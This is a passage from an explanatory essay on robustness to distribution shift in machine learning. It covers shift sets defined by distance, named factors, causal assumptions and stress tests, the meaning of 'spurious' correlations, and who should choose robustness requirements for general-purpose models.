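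One model predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. It was right for 81.7% of people in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. If people with the same recorded age, education and job have different chances of a high income in the two places, a model that makes the same prediction for them may have to do worse in one place to do well in the other. Adding a column for how well each person speaks English raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7% without lowering it in California. A missing variable can therefore make it seem harder than it is for one model to predict well in both populations.

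### Every distribution within a certain distance

A designer who doesn't know what will change can aim to make the model robust to every distribution within a fixed distance of the training data. This seems to require little knowledge, only a measure of distance and a radius, but it may not reduce the model's reliance on shortcuts.

The set of shifts could be defined by total variation distance, which dataset classification also estimates, measured over whole examples, including their labels. With a radius of 0.10, any kind of example can become up to 10 percentage points more common, including the kind that a model gets wrong. The background rule's worst-case error therefore rises from 5% to 15%, and the shape rule's from 10% to 20%. A larger radius raises both errors by the same amount, so the background rule still has the lower error. A designer would prefer the shape rule because they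 know that shape is less likely than background to become unreliable, but total variation distance doesn't reflect that knowledge.

The radius is also hard to choose. According to *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025), too broad a set makes a model overly conservative, too narrow a set misses real changes, and finding practical sets remains an open problem. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) analyses this trade-off. Once the radius exceeds the true shift, the set already includes the real test distribution, so enlarging it further no longer helps against that distribution, and the performance lost by preparing for worse ones eventually outweighs the gain from robustness. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the performance of methods that optimise for the worst case depended heavily on their settings.

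The definition of distance between distributions also matters. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) compares two common definitions and gives an example in which the optimal decision under one was less robust, as measured by the other, than the decision that minimised average loss in the data.

An analyst can narrow the set by limiting the direction of shifts as well as their size. In *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025), the analyst lists the kinds of change that seem possible, and the set includes only changes of those kinds that stay within the radius. For example, the analyst might allow the population to become older but not younger. This makes the set more realistic, but it requires knowledge about which changes are possible, which a plain radius seemed to make unnecessary.

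### Named factors that may vary

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) presents a method that lets designers specify which factors may change and by how much. Its main example is a model that predicts a disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. Doctors order the test more often for sick patients, so the order itself is evidence of disease, but a new hospital policy could change how strong that evidence is.

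In their simulation, 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones receive the test. A single number δ describes a change in policy:

new log-odds of a test = old log-odds + δ

| δ | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 27% |
| 0 | 27% | 73% |
| +2 | 73% | 95% |

Within these limits, reducing testing harmed the model more than increasing it, so the direction of a shift mattered as well as its size.

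The limits on a shift have to be sensible. If the testing rates for sick and healthy patients can change separately and without limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Thams and colleagues show that a different kind of set leads to the same unrealistic hospital. This set allows the model to be evaluated on the worst fifth of the healthy patients and the worst fifth of the sick ones. Since 27% of healthy patients receive the test and 27% of sick patients don't, the worst fifths can consist entirely of tested healthy people and untested sick people.

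Thams and colleagues can estimate the effect of a shift from the training distribution alone. They approximate the average loss as a quadratic function of δ. For one factor W (such as the test order) with causes Z (such as the disease), the slope at δ = 0 is

average over Z of cov(loss, W | Z)

If the model has larger losses on tested patients than on otherwise similar untested ones, more testing will raise its average loss.

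They also applied the method to a gender classifier for computer-generated portraits. They allowed changes in 31 numbers that describe how often attributes such as baldness and lipstick occur in different groups, and limited the combined size of the changes to 2. The worst shifts they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In a typical one, baldness rose from 4.7% to 10.9% among older women and fell from 37.8% to 21.4% among young men. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much. When they raised the limit to 8, the average loss of accuracy rose to 23%. Whether this classifier counts as robust depends largely on the limit, which the method does not provide.

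Designers also have to decide which changes can happen together. *RobustOPT* (2026), a paper about a system that helps people formulate such problems, describes a manufacturer that must buy 20 parts from four suppliers before prices are settled. The manufacturer could plan for a set of possible prices in which all four suppliers charge their highest price at once. Another set keeps the same price range for each supplier but caps the total increase, which may allow a cheaper plan. The manufacturer would still have to choose between these sets even with complete data on each supplier's prices.

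The main drawback of naming factors is that someone has to know them and the data have to include them. Thams and colleagues warn that a low worst-case loss gives false confidence if the set of shifts omits an important real change.

### Causal assumptions about what stays fixed

In a causal approach, the designer draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects, marks the relationships that may change by any amount, and looks for a predictor that none of those changes affect. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) shows that various kinds of shift from earlier work can be expressed as changes to particular arrows.

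This protects against very large shifts but discards useful information. In the laboratory example, a model that must withstand any testing policy could ignore the order and the result and use only the patient's age. Thams and colleagues call such predictors overly conservative when real changes are moderate. For the cows and camels, the same assumption would let the background's agreement range from 0 to 100%. The shape rule would then be the right choice even when agreement is known to stay between 92% and 98%, where using the background would produce fewer mistakes.

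The graph can also be wrong. Kostin and colleagues point out that the conditions for identifying causes are often hard to verify, and that ordinary training can outperform causal methods when shifts are limited or affect the label directly.

### Lists of stress tests

Nobody can draw a complete causal graph for photographs or language, so Eisenstein suggests using partial knowledge. For instance, the verdict of a film review should not depend on who the actors are, so a tester can change the actors' names and check whether the prediction changes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains that such a test checks a property that an analyst *believes* to be causally irrelevant, so its reliability depends on whether that belief is correct.

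A list of stress tests is a small shift set in which each member is a collection of examples. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe testing eye-disease models on images from a camera type absent from training, and skin-disease models on patients with different skin types. The main advantage of such a list is that anyone can look at the examples and argue about whether they are the right ones.

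Passing the tests, however, does not guarantee robustness to shifts outside the list. Vague requirements are little help in deciding what to list. Bell and Wang note that a "natural" shift could mean photographs from another city or from another continent, and a correlation might hold in another city but not on another continent. D'Amour and Heller expect any list to need regular revision, because the requirements and the world keep changing.

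*Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for tables of numbers that requires no new data. The test alters each input slightly at random and measures how much the predictions move. With what the paper calls a 2% budget, the alterations almost always stay within 6% of the input's standard deviation. The test covers only small changes, and it measures stability rather than correctness, so a model that gave everyone the same answer would get a perfect score. Prakash and colleagues say that one cannot expect a model to be robust to every kind of shift.

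### Shifts in directions absent from training

Kostin and colleagues asked what any method can guarantee when the test data shift in directions in which the training environments did not differ. They assume a linear model:

X = A + η  Y = β · X + ξ

A is the part of the inputs that changes between environments, while β, the true effect of the inputs, and the statistics of the noise terms η and ξ stay the same. The noise terms may be correlated, for instance through an unrecorded shared cause, so the correlation between X and Y in one environment is not enough to determine β. When A changes, X shifts but the statistics of ξ don't, so the resulting change in Y can be used to find β. This works only for inputs, or combinations of inputs, that shifted between environments.

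Suppose a model predicts blood pressure from age and salt intake. Patients' ages vary across the training clinics, but their salt intake does not. We can learn the effect of age from the data, but part of the correlation between salt and blood pressure might come from something else, such as income. If a new clinic's patients eat much more salt, we cannot tell from the training data how their blood pressure will differ.

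A simplified calculation shows what a cautious designer should do. Measure salt intake in units of its standard deviation, let the best weight for it in the training data be 0.6, and assume that its true effect is somewhere between −1 and 1. If the model gives salt a weight of w, and the shift in salt intake has an average square of s, the worst possible additional error is

s(1 + |w|)² + (w − 0.6)²

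The first term is the harm from the shift if the true effect is as large as possible and has the opposite sign to w. The second is the accuracy lost by moving away from the best weight for the training data.

| Size of shift, s | Best weight | Additional error, best weight | Additional error, weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
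| 0.6 | 0 | 0.96 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.36 | 5.12 |

As the possible shift grows, the model should rely less on salt, and from 0.6 upwards it should ignore salt. Kostin and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. Once shifts in unseen directions are large enough, the best model "abstains" from using those directions. Even then, its worst-case error keeps growing in proportion to s, because the true effect of the input is still there. For shifts in directions that the training environments covered, the best achievable worst-case error levels off instead. The limits of −1 and 1 have to come from outside the data, and without any such bound, the worst-case error could be infinite.

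Kostin and colleagues also tested this on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the activity of three genes strongly correlated with it. The training data came from ordinary cells and from cells in which one of the three genes had been switched off. When all the test cells had that same gene switched off, two methods that protect against the kinds of shift seen in training did best. When some of the test cells had a different gene switched off, those two methods did worse than ordinary least squares, so protecting against the wrong shifts can be worse than protecting against none. The new method did best in this case, and its lead grew with the share of cells with a different gene switched off.

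### What makes a correlation spurious?

Researchers also disagree about what they want a model to be robust against. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and recorded each paper's reasons for treating spurious correlations as a problem, allowing more than one reason per paper.

| Objection to the correlation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't hold in new data | 126 | 44% |
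| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A person wouldn't use it | 53 | 18% |
| It isn't causal | 12 | 4% |

In statistics, "spurious" means "not causal", which is the rarest objection in the table. Many of the papers never defined the term, so Bell and Wang often had to infer its meaning from a paper's stated motivation. The counts therefore show how researchers justify their concern better than how they formally define the term.

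All of these objections apply to the metal token that helped the pneumonia detector recognise hospitals, but only some apply to other cues. The range of the tides predicts how bright the night will be, because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation isn't causal, but it is stable and a model could safely use it. Mentions of minority groups in online comments predict toxicity because people direct a lot of abuse at these groups, and the correlation may well persist. Yet a filter that relies on it will remove harmless comments by and about the people it should protect.

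Whether a cue counts as relevant can depend on something as arbitrary as the list of labels. Bell and Wang describe an ImageNet photograph of a person proudly holding up a fish. Its label is "tench", and the dataset has no label for an angler, so everything except the fish counts as irrelevant, even though the photographer probably saw the angler as the main subject. Requiring models to use the same cues as people has other problems, because perception varies between cultures and developers often want a model to do better than people.

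Eisenstein connects the causal meaning with stability. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise. It is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. How often people mention a subject tends to vary more between settings than the meanings of words do, so correlations without a causal basis are more likely to fail. This is a good reason to use causal knowledge when choosing a shift set, although the tides example shows that it isn't a strict rule.

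Some cues don't fit a simple division into causal and spurious. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that the label often depends on features that researchers call spurious. Negation is an example. Answering "contradiction" whenever "not" appears is a shortcut, but a model has to use the word to understand the sentence. It would therefore be wrong to remove the word's correlation with the label or to make predictions insensitive to the word.

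Of the objections to a cue, instability is the one that a set of shifts captures most directly. Harm is harder to capture, because a cue can be objectionable even if it never lowers accuracy. Thams and colleagues give the example of a medical model that depends on patients' race. Even if it performed well under every shift in the set, people could have good ethical reasons to reject it.

### When the unwanted cue is the useful one

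The traces that cameras and compression leave in images are unwanted when a model has to recognise objects. Stojnić and colleagues suspected that these traces would help a model tell photographs from AI-generated pictures, a task where fine pixel detail matters more than the subject. They reused the networks they had trained on ImageNet with different degrees of correlation between compression and class. They classified each picture as real or generated by finding the labeled example whose features in a network were most similar.

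The network trained on the original ImageNet detected generated pictures with an average accuracy of 57.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained with strong correlations were worse at recognising objects but noticeably better at detecting generated pictures, and the gain varied between image generators. These are weak detectors, but the experiment supports the idea that sensitivity to such traces partly explains why some much stronger image models detect generated pictures well.

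Sensitivity to these traces is therefore a defect in a model that sorts holiday photographs but helps one that detects fakes. The detector still needs to be robust to its own set of shifts, including changes in compression. If all the real pictures in its training data were compressed and the generated ones were not, it could learn to detect compression instead, and it would then fail on generated pictures that people had compressed to share.

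### Who should choose the set for a general-purpose model?

The developer of a general image or language model doesn't know all the ways people will use it. The developer could prepare the model for every plausible use, but this makes it less accurate for some users. Suppose the background matches the label in 92% to 98% of images for one customer and in 50% to 95% for another. A single rule for both should use shape, which gives the first customer an error rate of 10% instead of the 2% to 8% they would get by using the background. With thousands of customers, the combined set of shifts might become so broad that the model could use very few cues.

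Another answer is to let whoever builds a particular product choose, since D'Amour and Heller stress that good requirements depend on the context of use. This is often practical. The method of Thams and colleagues needs only a model's losses on a set of examples and a record of the relevant factors, so a hospital could check a commercial model without access to its internals. Liu and colleagues found that even a small validation set from the target population helps a lot. A photo service could add the correction layer of Stojnić and colleagues to a general model, while a forensic laboratory could leave it out. This suggests that developers of general models should be wary of permanently removing a cue that some users may need.

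But the builder of a product may not share the interests of the people it affects. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) proposes that these people help choose the tests. Developers, activists, journalists, expert witnesses and individuals would each collect examples that matter to them and set a pass mark. Whenever someone claimed that a system was fair, others would then ask, "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?" Some groups could keep their tests private so that developers could not train on them.

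Tests written by different groups bring in knowledge that developers lack and make disagreements visible, but they don't resolve those disagreements. Lopez-Paz and colleagues accept that the tests may be incompatible, in which case no model can pass them all. Somebody must then decide which failures are acceptable, or restrict what the model may be used for. Groups with little money or time may also be unable to collect good examples, so the model could go untested on what matters to them.

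Regulators can set minimum requirements for products with a defined purpose. D'Amour and Heller mention the rules for medical devices, which can require clinical validation and review by accredited bodies. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to validate, so such requirements fit the products built on it better than the model itself. The model's developer can still make those products easier to validate by publishing which shifts it has tested, including those on which the model failed.
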